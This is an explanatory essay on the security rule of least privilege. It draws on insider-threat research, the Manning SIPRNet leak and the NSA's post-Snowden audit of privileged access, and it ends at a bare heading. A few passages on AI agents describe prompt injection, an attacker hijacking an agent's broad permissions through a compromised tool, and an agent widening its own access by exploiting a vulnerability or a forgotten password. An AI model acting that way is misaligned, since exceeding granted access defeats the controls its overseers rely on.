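# Whether least privilege survives when broad access is what makes a worker useful

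## What least privilege asks and what broad access is worth

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a person or program should have only the permissions its work requires. For example, a payroll clerk can open salary records but not engineering drawings, and a backup program can copy files but not change them. Governments, standards bodies and nearly all textbooks on the subject endorse the rule. It applies to employees, contractors and ordinary software, and more recently to AI systems that do office and programming work with little supervision.

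Least privilege slows work because nobody can say in advance exactly what a job will require, and a worker who lacks a permission has to stop and ask for it. This happens more often when the work is more varied. Broad access therefore most helps workers who are useful because they move between many systems and files, such as intelligence analysts, system administrators, emergency doctors, and now AI agents. Whether organisations can hold such workers to narrow permissions depends on time and money as much as on security.

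### The rule and the reason for it

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard statement of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on how a shared computer keeps its users' data apart. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that if only a few programs hold a privilege, investigators have only a few to check when someone misuses it.

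Saltzer and Schroeder treated need to know, the military rule for classified material, as an example of least privilege. A security clearance is a judgement about a person, and it does not entitle that person to read everything at the level of the clearance. Someone must also decide that the person needs the particular item. Under the definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary, which takes its wording from the executive order on classified information, the recipient must require access to specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". In a second version of the definition, an authorised holder of the information makes that decision. An analyst with a top-secret clearance who works on one country therefore has no automatic claim to top-secret files about another.

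Both rules appeal largely because they work without any knowledge of what the worker wants. An employer can vet and train people but cannot inspect their motives. In *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, Sinclair and Smith drew on conversations with technologists in finance, health care and other industries. They sorted harmful insiders into those who intend harm, those who take an opportunity when one appears, and those who make mistakes. Removing a permission that the work never needed reduces what all three groups can do, though Sinclair and Smith conceded that a determined and resourceful insider remains very hard to stop.

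The case for least privilege is even stronger for AI models. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model never to do something gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and that the probability varies with the input. If a model refuses improper requests 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the 1% it accepts. However the model behaves, it cannot use a permission it does not have, as long as the software enforcing the limit has no vulnerabilities. But *Back to the Future*, a 2026 NIST post on AI agents and identity, warns that even a tightly limited agent may widen its own access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten password.

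Least privilege also can't prevent people from misusing access their jobs require. A clerk whose job is to change salaries can change the wrong one on purpose, even after all unneeded permissions have been removed.

### The vocabulary of access

A permission is a right to read, change or run a particular resource on a computer system. NIST defines *privilege* in much the same way, and banks use the term "entitlement". Access can vary in the kind of permissions granted as well as their number, because the right to read a file is separate from the right to write to it.

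Sinclair and Smith described access permissions as a table. Each row is a worker, each column is a resource, and each box lists what that worker may do to that resource. Least privilege means keeping the boxes as empty as the work allows. A company with tens of thousands of employees can hardly fill in each box separately, so it uses roles. A role is a named set of permissions given to everyone who does a certain job, such as "ward nurse" or "loan officer". Roles make the table manageable, but each holder tends to get every permission that any holder might need.

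A privileged user is someone, usually a system administrator, who has more rights over a system than its ordinary users. NIST's definition of *privileged user* describes such a person as authorised "(and therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. Trust follows from the authorisation here, because an organisation that grants those rights is relying on the person, whatever it knows about them.

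Access can also be limited in time. Standing access is permission that a worker holds all the time, whether or not the current task uses it. Just-in-time access is permission that a worker receives for one task and loses when the task ends. Smith (2012) gave everyday examples from Unix and Windows, where a user can take on administrator rights for a single operation and otherwise work without them. An emergency override, often called break-glass, lets a worker take access that the rules would otherwise refuse, as long as the worker gives a reason and accepts an audit afterwards.

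An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a command line, a browser or company software. Christodorescu and colleagues described the process as a loop in which the model calls one tool after another until it finishes a task the user has stated in ordinary language. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists pursuing underspecified objectives as a characteristic of such systems, meaning that the user says what is wanted and the agent works out the steps. Some agents run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and some show the user a permission prompt, a request to approve one action before it runs. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that employees do not share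 in the same form, in which an outsider plants text in a web page, file or message and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction.

### Too little, too much, and who knows the difference

Sinclair and Smith described three nested sets of permissions for an employee called Alice. The middle set, Y, contains the permissions her job requires. If she holds only a smaller set, Z, she is under-privileged and may be unable to do her work. If she holds a larger set, X, she is over-privileged, and the extra permissions can lead to misuse or accidents.

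The picture implies that somebody knows where Y is. According to Sinclair and Smith, security researchers often proceed as if this were true, assuming that a correct policy exists for the organisation, that the organisation at some point identified and implemented it, and that it has stayed correct while staff, systems and goals changed. The practitioners Sinclair and Smith spoke to doubted all three assumptions.

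A correct access policy may not exist. Many schemes begin by asking technologists, managers and users to list all the access that everyone needs. One senior security professional called this ludicrous, because business staff have no time for it and no such group could write down all the nuances of how the enterprise really operates. Emergencies make it even harder to write a correct policy. At an oil refinery, the rules required a password for the control room, but the password was posted on the door because anyone nearby has to be able to go in and turn things off in a fire. In a power-grid control room, anyone present could do anything. A policy cannot allow the access people need in an emergency and also offer much protection on an ordinary day.

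Even when a correct policy is conceivable, it can be hard to put in place. A contact in financial services said the need to grant access quickly had led to shared passwords and tangled controls, until no one knew who had access to what, or why. The chief information security officer of a large US corporation reportedly spent the first part of each day working around security policies their own group had introduced.

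The last assumption fails through routine job changes. Alice moves to another department, receives the permissions for her new job and keeps the old ones. Nobody complains, because the extra permissions don't break anything. A company that is merging with a competitor, or that moves people between projects several times a year, leaves thousands of employees with old permissions at once. Banks periodically review who holds which permissions, largely to catch these leftovers.

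This evidence is anecdotal because, as Sinclair and Smith explained, people who admit to breaking IT policy can get themselves and their employers into trouble. They based their view that over-privileging is common on many conversations rather than a count. NIST's more recent post, which drew on public comments and talks with companies, is consistent with that view. It still lists broad role-based permissions and their gradual accumulation as unsolved problems.

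### Specialists and generalists

A worked illustration, with invented numbers, shows why varied work puts so much strain on the rule. Suppose a system has 100 permissions and each task uses 5 of them, drawn at random. A worker who does one task needs 5. For a worker who does many, take any single permission: the chance that a given task leaves it unused is 0.95, so the chance that 40 tasks all leave it unused is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 0.13. The expected number of permissions that the worker will have needed at least once is

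100 × (1 − 0.95^40) ≈ 87.

Ten tasks require about 40 of the 100 permissions, and twenty require about 64. After forty tasks, a policy that grants "what the job requires" withholds only 13, so it follows least privilege but restricts very little. A limit set for each task still withholds 95 at any moment, however many tasks the worker does.

Because real tasks are not drawn at random, a tax accountant's forty tasks may all fall within the same fifteen permissions, and limiting access by job then works well. The numbers apply to a generalist, and the closer a worker is to being one, the more the protection has to come from limiting access by task.

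AI agents are built to be generalists, and Christodorescu and colleagues showed what limiting their access by task would involve. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but should have no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. No developer could have written this policy beforehand, because it depends on the user's request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change. Wiping the agent's working memory and deriving a new policy from scratch is secure, but it loses what the agent has learned. Keeping the memory means that possibly hostile text from a web page is present while the system decides what the agent may do next. If the issue turns out to depend on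 a second one, a good agent would read that too.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST published for comment, lists among its open questions how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

### When to grant a permission

A simple comparison helps to sort good grants from bad ones. Let p be the chance that someone misuses a standing permission in the course of a year, L the loss if that happens, n the number of times a year that the work calls for the permission, and c the cost of the delay each time the worker has to ask for it. Standing access is worth granting when

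p × L < n × c.

In another invented example, standing permission to read a customer database carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse per worker per year, and a misuse would cost the firm $20 million. The expected loss is $20,000 per worker per year. Each worker needs the database 200 times a year, and requesting access each time would waste $50 of time, or $10,000 a year. The firm should refuse standing access and accept the delays.

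A team of ten such workers loses $100,000 a year to delays, and its manager hears about them every week. The chance that none of the ten misuses the permission in five years is about 95%. About nineteen in twenty managers who grant the access will therefore see five years of faster work with no harm, and will conclude from experience that the grant was safe. Across a firm with a hundred of these teams, the same decision saves $10 million a year in delays but costs $20 million a year in expected losses. This can happen without any manager being careless, because each manager deals with the delays constantly, while the losses are rare and borne by the whole firm.

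In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an AI purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and alters contracts and approves payments in the agent's name.

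The bias can also run the other way. A security office that is blamed for leaks but never for delays will refuse too much. A panel of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, made that complaint about the classification system in 2004. The Federation of American Scientists (2004) reported that the panel wanted risk "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)" rather than minimised, which had been the usual aim. The Washington Times (2004) carried the criticism that the existing system had no way to trade security against operational needs. The panel proposed judging the risk of each transaction. Showing a document once, on a secure terminal, to a cleared reader is less dangerous than giving the same reader a paper copy, but a rule based only on the document's classification treats the two alike. The Federation noted that the panel had not examined the bureaucratic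 interests that the old system served, which are much the same as the manager's incentives.

The four quantities vary widely between trades. Sinclair and Smith observed that a delayed purchase order may have no serious consequence, whereas missing information before an operation can kill a patient, and there a single refusal may outweigh years of small risks. The cost of delay can also change. If approval took seconds and each request cost $5 instead of $50, refusing standing access in the example would cost only $1,000 a year per worker, and it would be far easier to persuade a manager to refuse it.

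Refusing access does not reduce the risk to zero, which weakens the comparison. Workers who cannot get access find another way. One organisation installed proximity detectors to log people out when they walked away from their computers, and staff defeated them by putting Styrofoam cups over the sensors. The organisation gave up after several rounds of refinement. A clinician who had no efficient approved way to get a second opinion pasted medical images into PowerPoint and emailed them to an outside colleague, outside any monitoring. Under-privileging can therefore produce over-privileging that is worse because nobody has a record of it.

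### What "survive" could mean

Least privilege has survived well in textbooks and official guidance. Smith reviewed twelve textbooks from the decade before 2012 and found that almost all of them recognised the principle, usually by that name, while several of the other principles from 1975 had fallen out of use. In 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners called strict adherence to least privilege critical for AI agents and advised organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access.

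A harder test is whether the permissions workers hold stay close to the ones they use. A company can pass the first test because every permission comes from an approved role, yet fail this one because the roles are far too large. NIST's post suggests that many companies fail it. Just-in-time access is still not in general use, and early users of AI agents are putting features and quick returns ahead of security.

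An organisation may instead let permissions grow and rely on monitoring how people use them. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of relying on such records, since an intruder able to alter the data might alter the record too. According to Smith, logging has nevertheless become an essential feature of every secure system, and the directorate's advice to deny agents any write access to logs partly answers the objection. Unlike narrow permissions, though, monitoring depends on people's motives, because a log deters only those who expect to be caught and mind the consequences. It also can't stop a theft in progress unless someone is watching live and can step in.

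## Intelligence sharing after September 11 and the Manning disclosures

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government concluded that its agencies had kept too much from one another, and it widened access to intelligence. In 2010 an army private in Iraq used that wider access to copy hundreds of thousands of classified documents. Within a decade, both narrow and broad access had harmed the government, and officials argued about both in public.

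### Why need to know took the blame

Intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in compartments, sets of files that only people on an access list may open, whatever their clearance. Officials had begun to cut back compartments before the September 11 attacks. The Moynihan Commission, which reported on government secrecy in 1997, found that agencies had moved large amounts of information into the ordinary Confidential, Secret and Top Secret levels, where more people could use it. But it still thought that agencies classified too much and talked about managing risk more than they practised it.

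The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, went further in 2004 and criticised need to know itself. In January 2000 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, held information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. Other agencies could have had it by asking, but none did. In other cases, information went only through a compartmented channel, or the rules forbade an answer when someone asked. The commission concluded that need to know works only if somebody can tell in advance who will use a piece of information. An analyst can hardly demonstrate a need for a report they have never heard of, and the officer holding it doesn't know what the analyst is working on.

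Incentives made this worse, because officials faced criminal, civil or administrative penalties for sharing too much and no penalty for sharing too little. The commission wanted agencies to replace "need-to-know" with a culture of "need-to-share".

The commission's design was more cautious than the slogan, with controls on access to data rather than to the whole network. An agency would first write each report in its most shareable form, separating the facts from the sources and methods behind them. Users in other agencies could search for the report and request more detail. The network would grant or refuse each request by rule and record who had made it.

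The WMD Commission's *Information sharing* (2005), a chapter of its report on the failed intelligence about Iraq's weapons, similarly argued that a rigid need-to-know rule cannot work on a network, because whoever posts a report cannot know when some distant user will need it. Early doubts about Curveball, an Iraqi informant who turned out to be unreliable, had not reached many of the analysts who relied on him. The commission wrote that the security side had so far held "all the trump cards", and it asked for risk management, in which one official would weigh the harm from a leak against the harm from withholding, and answer for both.

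The chapter also warned that adding scores of users to a network without adequate controls could get agents killed or ruin technical systems that had cost billions of dollars. It recommended strong identity checks and audits that included asking people why they had opened a particular report. For the most sensitive files, it proposed a catalogue in which a searcher could see that a restricted item existed, read a brief summary and find a contact who could quickly decide on access. It also suggested terminals that could not write to a CD, and noted that all of this technology was already on sale.

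### Pricing a secret

The JASON scientists, who in 2004 had urged the Pentagon to accept as much risk as it could tolerate, found that troops were already working around the classification rules. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) quoted the panel's examples. The military treated images from Predator drones over Iraq as unclassified and protected them with improvised practices, and staff underclassified documents so they could carry them between meetings. According to The Washington Times, the panel called the clearance process so slow that large numbers of troops were in practice "unclearable". William Leonard, who ran the office that oversees federal secrecy, broadly agreed, but he distinguished the battlefield from the Washington bureaucracy. He added that rule changes after September 11 let agencies share secrets with unauthorised people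 in an emergency.

JASON proposed first deciding how many secret and top secret documents the country could tolerate losing each year. The numbers had to be above zero, since otherwise "all operations stop". Agencies would then widen distribution until the expected losses reached the limit.

Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, an IBM research report, described how this would work in three phases. The organisation first estimates the risk of each access, then caps the risk it will take with any one document, and finally caps the total. If p is the chance that a given access leads to disclosure and L is the damage that would follow, the organisation requires that

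sum of (p × L) over all accesses ≤ H,

where H is the total expected harm that it will accept over a period. It issues tokens worth H, and each reader pays p × L in tokens for each access.

Suppose a system gives an analyst 2,000 tokens a month and deducts 1 for reading a cable on screen and 20 for copying it to a disc. Reading 60 cables a day for 25 days uses 1,500 tokens, which leaves enough for 25 copies. Copying 250,000 cables would use 5 million tokens, so the system would stop the analyst almost at once. This budget limits what one person can take without requiring anyone to predict which cables the analyst will need, so it meets the 9/11 Commission's main objection to "need to know".

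The difficulty is setting accurate prices. Molloy and colleagues answered that every access rule depends on guesses about risk, and that a cap on tokens holds even when the guesses are poor. The cap does limit the tokens spent, but if an agency prices cables that name informants at a hundredth of their real risk, the same budget permits a hundred times the harm the agency meant to allow. The IBM researchers also acknowledged that employees might hoard tokens, that honest workers might run out, and that a foreign service might fund a spy's purchases. In their simulations, an internal market in tokens produced more benefit for a given amount of risk than either central allocation or a conventional system of clearance levels. But the simulations assumed that people could put usable numbers on benefit and damage, which would be the hardest step for intelligence agencies.

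Ordinary software was another obstacle. In *Using the Flask Security Architecture to Facilitate Risk Adaptable Access Controls*, NSA researchers Gregory and Loscocco wrote that commonly deployed systems could not reliably enforce rules that change with the situation.

### How State Department cables reached the military's network

Senior officials took up the new language quickly. In March 2004, nine years before Edward Snowden disclosed the NSA's files, *New IPT*, an internal NSA notice about a data-sharing team, quoted the agency's director and deputy director as saying, "It is not about the need to know, but rather the need to share." Congress also passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004. The Act ordered an Information Sharing Environment, a framework of policies and technology for passing terrorism information between federal, state and local bodies. It also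 called for technology that would limit each user's access by role.

Linking the agencies' computers was harder. In AFCEA's *Horizontal Integration Challenges Intelligence Planners*, Charles Allen, then the CIA's assistant director for collection, called the need "very urgent" but said policy, culture and turf were by far the biggest barriers. He said that planners had long talked about multilevel security, in which one system holds material of several classifications and shows each user only what that user is allowed to see, but that no one had taken the risk of building it. The military therefore kept using separate networks and moving files between them by hand.

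One of these networks was SIPRNet, the Defense Department's worldwide network for material classified up to Secret. In 2006 the State Department set up Net-Centric Diplomacy, a database of diplomatic cables, and connected it to SIPRNet, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, explained the decision at a hearing in March 2011 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, 2012). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had asked for the cables and paid for the work. The State Department chose which cables to post but let the Defense Department decide which of its people could read them. Kennedy said it would be a grave mistake for diplomats to try to say which private or lieutenant in another agency should get which cable.

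The Defense Department did not make that choice either. Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told the senators that each site on SIPRNet set its own access rules, and that anything without a password was open to every user who searched for it. The cables had no password. He confirmed that hundreds of thousands of people could access such material. Dark Reading's *DOD Taking Steps To Prevent Another Cablegate* reported a later plan to issue 500,000 identity cards to SIPRNet users, which suggests how many people used the network.

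Broad access let analysts in Iraq work faster. Ferguson said that troops could download data from any open database on SIPRNet and carry it on removable media to other networks, including those of coalition partners. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the committee, described military and intelligence units that used information from one raid to plan another within an hour. There is less evidence that analysts needed the cables. Senator Susan Collins asked why an analyst in Iraq could read cables about countries unrelated to the job. Kennedy explained who had requested the database and who was supposed to control it, but named no operation that had depended on such a cable.

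### What Manning took and what was missing

Chelsea Manning, then known as Bradley Manning, was an army private who provided intelligence support to military operations in Iraq. Manning copied documents from SIPRNet onto CDs and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. At the 2011 hearing, Collins put the total at about 260,000 State Department cables and 90,000 intelligence reports. A court-martial convicted Manning in 2013.

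Ferguson told the Senate Committee that Manning's rank mattered less than the job, because the military grants access according to a person's responsibilities. On that view, Manning was an authorised reader, and a check of clearance and employment would have found nothing wrong. But Collins said the military had failed to notice more than a quarter of a million downloads in less than two months. Over 60 days, that is more than 4,000 a day, or about one every 20 seconds around the clock. No analyst reads at that rate, so even a generous daily limit could have stopped the copying without interrupting anyone's work.

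The networks in Iraq lacked technical limits that were already in use in the United States. Many agencies inside the United States had blocked removable media for a decade or more. The Pentagon began installing the Host Based Security System, which monitors individual computers, in 2008, and about 40% of its systems in the continental United States had it by the time of the leak. None of the systems in the war zone did. Ferguson said the networks there were "cobbled together" from many kinds of equipment, so engineers had to adapt the software to each one. Commanders did not want to delay the flow of information during that work. The military had disabled USB drives but left CD drives working.

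"We took a risk," Ferguson said. Commanders had reasoned that the users had all passed background investigations, and most security staff were worried about outside intruders. A 2007 law had required audit tools on classified systems. Supervisors had reportedly seen warning signs in Manning's behaviour, including an assault on colleagues, but Ferguson said they lacked the training to put such signs together and sometimes feared that reporting them would reflect badly on themselves.

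The number of readers matters too, even if nearly all of them are loyal. Suppose that 500,000 people can read a database and each has a one in a million chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^500,000 ≈ 39%.

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but no background investigation could plausibly promise anything better.

### The repair and its cost

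In July 2010, after WikiLeaks published military documents, the State Department asked its ambassadors to assess any diplomatic material among them. By August it was preparing the ambassadors for a release of cables. It did not cut the link between its database and SIPRNet until late November, when the press and WikiLeaks announced the release. The cables remained available on the top secret network, JWICS, and through the older system that automatically sent them to more than 65 agencies.

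The Defense Department concentrated on limiting copying. It disabled writing to removable media on about 88% of SIPRNet machines. The other 12%, mostly in war zones, kept the ability under controls such as shared kiosks where two people had to be present. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011), new software on those machines would report every write operation and every unauthorised attempt in real time. Where the software was not yet in place, technicians removed the CD drives or the programs that ran them.

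Restricting what people could read took longer. Teresa Takai, the Pentagon's chief information officer, expected every SIPRNet user to have an identity card by the end of 2012, but the cards would only establish who someone was. Staff would then have to go through the databases and match each role to the information it required, and Takai gave no date for finishing that. The emptywheel blog post *One Year After Collateral Murder Release* pointed out that the State Department could already track who opened which data, while the Defense Department was at least a year from doing so across its networks.

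Monitoring grew in the meantime, and President Obama ordered a government-wide insider threat programme in 2011. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) published written answers in which Takai and Ferguson described a new ability to detect anomalous behaviour on SIPRNet. They argued that knowing about the monitoring would itself deter users from "willful mischief", though this would work only on users who care about being caught.

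Officials maintained that the new controls did little to hinder users. Ferguson told Lieberman that with kiosks and a two-person rule the forces could "still move at the same speed". He gave no timings and was defending his own department's policy, but the claim is plausible because most analysts need to read many files and transfer few. Kennedy said that State was sharing as much as before. During the period when it posted about 250,000 cables to the SIPRNet database, it sent 2.4 million through its other channels. Users who had only SIPRNet did lose a searchable collection, and nobody at the hearing had measured what they could no longer do without it. The department was already considering a replacement.

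The leak itself discouraged sharing. Kennedy said that some foreign governments had become less willing to confide in American diplomats. Corin Stone, who was responsible for information sharing across the intelligence agencies, thought that inside government the leak mainly affected people who already worried about whether others would protect what they shared.

### Whether every analyst needed everything

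The argument for broad reading rights is strongest in counterterrorism. The interim director of the National Counterterrorism Center told the WMD Commission that analysts there must be able to search all intelligence, because a document's link to terrorism is often not obvious. A catalogue would only partly serve them. A short summary may leave out the name that matters, and some summaries are too sensitive to circulate. The contact who grants access must also answer quickly, even at night and in wartime. Collins favoured access by role but warned that narrow definitions could bring back the days when agencies shared nothing.

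These are good reasons for letting a specialised group search widely, but they do not extend easily to several hundred thousand users of a general military network. The State Department limited its own staff by role, so the French desk and the Japan desk received different material. Broad access to SIPRNet also did not prevent the sharing failures that Collins listed from the same period. An American embassy in Africa received a credible warning about Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, but the warning did not reach the counterterrorism centre in time. A joint terrorism task force knew that Major Nidal Hasan had been in contact with a terrorist suspect but did not tell the army before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood. In both cases, an open database was no substitute for sending the information to the office that needed it.

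There were also options between open and closed files. The expected yearly loss from leaks is roughly N × q × L, where N is the number of readers, q is the chance that any one of them leaks, and L is the damage from a leak. Locking out nine users in ten reduces this loss tenfold. Limiting each user to 2,500 of the 250,000 cables a year would reduce it a hundredfold if damage were proportional to the number of documents taken, and few users would notice the limit. Damage isn't really proportional, because a single cable can expose an informant, so the most dangerous items still need a restricted list of readers. For the rest, limits on volume and copying would have given far more protection per hour of lost work than a return to need to know.

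The Markle Foundation, whose task force had supplied much of the 9/11 Commission's thinking, drew much the same lesson. It opposed any retreat from sharing and asked for audits of changes in behaviour, finer access controls and an "authorized use" standard, which bases access on the user's purpose. Both commissions had proposed similar measures before the State Department connected its database. The military had adopted the sharing but postponed most of the controls, which saved time and money in the short run.

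Officials have continued to complain about compartments. Defense Daily's *Integrating Data Across Classification Levels A Challenge For AI* reported on a paper that General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, wrote with Richard Shultz. They called the division of data between classification levels the biggest obstacle to using AI effectively with forces in the field, and noted that every step in handling the data had required a person. In January 2024 the Pentagon announced new classification rules for space programmes that let officials move material out of the most restricted compartments and share more of it with allies and companies. A 2025 presidential order against "information silos" applied similar reasoning to civilian records.

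## The NSA's attempt to cut administrator access after Snowden

Edward Snowden copied about 1.5 million classified documents from the National Security Agency's networks in 2012 and 2013. For most of that time he was a contract system administrator in Hawaii. The NSA responded with 40 security measures, one of which was to reduce the number of people with administrator rights. Three years later, Defense Department auditors found that the number had risen steadily from the first count the agency could substantiate.

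### What Snowden's job let him reach

The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Snowden worked for Dell, which supplied technical staff to the NSA, and part of his job was to move large numbers of files between servers. In July 2012 he began collecting documents with wget and DownThemAll, two automatic bulk-download programs that were already on the classified networks for administrators to use. He wrote short scripts that listed the addresses of web pages, and gathered whatever he found on the NSA's internal sites and on the classified sites of other agencies.

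Snowden used his administrator rights to search other employees' personal network drives and copy what interested him. He also asked several colleagues for their credentials, which gave him access to files he could not open himself. One of those colleagues later lost their security clearance and resigned.

Of these methods, only the search of personal drives clearly depended on administrator rights. But Snowden's job also helped hide the copying. It did not set off the NSA's alerts for abnormal network traffic because moving large amounts of data was his normal work. When a fellow administrator asked about his unusually full personal drive, Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. Administrators have to move and back up files but not necessarily read them, and the NSA's systems did not enforce that distinction.

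The committee thought fairly simple changes would have stopped the theft or greatly reduced it. The NSA could have detected the misuse of tools like wget, disabled removable media for staff who didn't need it for their work, and required a second person for transfers to such media. None of these changes would have stopped administrators from running the network.

Snowden called the committee's review a "parade of falsity" (Common Dreams, *House Intel Report Accidentally Exonerating Says Snowden*, 2016). The committee did not interview him or his co-workers. It relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers, which weakens its claims about his character and motives. Its technical account rests on the NSA's own forensic work and is probably more reliable.

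### The promises of 2013

In August 2013 General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a conference in New York that the agency was "reducing our system administrators by about 90 percent". Snowden had been one of about 1,000 such administrators, according to The Fiscal Times. Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013) reported Alexander's argument that machines were probably better at transferring data and securing networks than the people who had been doing it. The cuts would take several years as the agency moved to a cloud system, according to The Washington Times (2013). Silicon UK's *NSA To Lay Off 90 Percent Of Its System Administrators* reported that the NSA had always planned to automate much of this work and would now do it faster.

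Automation reduces the number of people with broad access, but it gives that access to software, which someone has to administer. That person may be able to reach more than any single administrator could before.

Alexander also introduced two-person access, which prevents an employee from reaching sensitive equipment or information without a second employee. This made his plan to cut the number of administrators harder to carry out, because the rule requires more staff time. If 1,000 administrators spent a tenth of their time on work that required a second person, the rule would take up the time of another 100 full-time staff, which is as many administrators as Alexander proposed to keep. The two measures were compatible only if automation first removed most of the hands-on work.

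Congress also wanted a two-person rule and fewer administrators. The House Intelligence Committee listed orders to the NSA to apply the rule to administrators in Tier 3 of a three-tier ranking and to some in Tier 2. It also listed an order to the Director of National Intelligence to try to reduce the number in Tier 3 across all the agencies.

Inside the NSA, these plans became part of a campaign called Secure-the-Net, which began in June 2013. Its 40 initiatives were meant to tighten controls on computer systems, tighten controls on data, and increase oversight of staff. The director wanted all of them finished by June 2015. That month, the NSA told the House and Senate intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

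### What the auditors found

Congress ordered an independent check, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General finished its audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, in August 2016. The audit became public in June 2017, after The New York Times sued for its release.

The auditors picked seven initiatives that they considered most important for controlling privileged users and protecting against insiders. They visited four sites, in Washington, Texas, Utah and North Carolina, where they interviewed staff, inspected machine rooms and tested whether the controls worked. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reached these verdicts:

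| Initiative | Verdict | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new model for system administration | Effective | Rights divided into tiers according to assigned tasks |
| Count administrators and remove rights not needed | Effective | A count made, and rights removed under the tiered model |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
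| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partial | Not extended to all high-risk administrators |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective | Not in place for all privileged users |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | Number rose after the first count |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to use removable media | Not effective | Number rose after the first count |

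Two-stage authentication requires administrators to prove who they are in at least two ways, such as with a password and a physical token.

The NSA had recorded at least four of the seven as complete, and the auditors rated two of those four ineffective. That rate may not hold for the whole campaign, because the auditors chose high-risk initiatives rather than a random sample. But the two ineffective initiatives show that "34 of 40" was a weak measure of progress.

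The second and sixth verdicts in the table can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The auditors credited the NSA with identifying its administrators and taking rights from some people who did not need them, but faulted it because the total number of privileged users did not fall. An agency can remove rights from many people and still end up with more privileged users than it started with if it grants them to even more people.

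### How the count of privileged users rose

Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. In June 2013 it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a figure from a spreadsheet kept by hand. When the auditors asked for the spreadsheet, officials no longer had it. The auditors also asked repeatedly how many people had privileged access before and after the cut, and how many had lost that access, but the NSA could not document any of these numbers.

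The NSA made the cut between July and September 2013. The agency's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that it had "arbitrarily" removed privileged access from a group of users. Those who wanted it back had to email a justification to the security directorate and another office, and the NSA considered each request before restoring access. Several privileged users confirmed to the auditors that they had gone through this process. Auditors call it a zero-based approach because everyone starts with no access and must justify getting it. The NSA applied it to only one group of privileged users.

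According to the NSA's records, it finished reducing administrator access in July 2013. People began asking for their access back that month.

The re-applications gave the NSA a list of privileged users that it could support. The auditors thought the agency should have used that list as the baseline for reductions. Instead, it compared the new count with the earlier, unsupported figure and reported the difference as a reduction. The auditors reconstructed the later totals from emails dating back to March 2014. They described "a continued and consistent increase" in privileged users once enrolment began, on a timeline that ran to May 2016.

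Officials blacked out every count before releasing the audit, including the target, so the public knows that the number of privileged users rose but not by how much. The released text does not mention Alexander's plan to cut system administrators by 90%. System administrators are only one kind of privileged user, so the audit does not strictly show what became of that plan.

A hypothetical example shows why the missing spreadsheet mattered. An agency guesses that it has 1,500 privileged users, makes them all re-apply, approves 1,000 and announces a cut of one third. If it really had 1,000 to begin with, the number has not fallen. If the total then grows to 1,300, the agency has 300 more privileged users than it started with, but its records still show a reduction.

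### The people allowed to carry data out

The NSA restricts the use of removable media to people it calls data transfer agents. Their number followed almost the same course. The agency kept its list of agents by hand, and the file became corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials estimated the total but acknowledged that they could not substantiate the estimate.

In January 2014 the NSA required everyone who wanted this permission to request it, and requests came in until March. The number of requests was lower than the officials' estimate, and they treated the difference as a reduction and closed the initiative that month. Over the next 12 months the number of approved agents rose at each point the auditors checked. The released audit omits these totals too.

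The deputy chief information officer explained that the NSA had designed the exercise to overhaul the process so that it could identify and vet every agent, not to reduce their number, although the initiative's title described it as a reduction. This was worthwhile because the agency had previously had no reliable list of the people authorized to take classified files off a computer, but vetting people more carefully does not reduce how much each of them can take.

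Some of the recorded growth in both groups may not reflect new access. The NSA made only some privileged users re-enrol at first, so part of the later rise could have come from registering people who already had the rights. The audit also describes the totals for data transfer agents as cumulative. If the agency added new approvals without subtracting people who had left, the total could only go up. The auditors treated both increases as real, and neither number fell even if these explanations are right.

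### Why a single purge does not last

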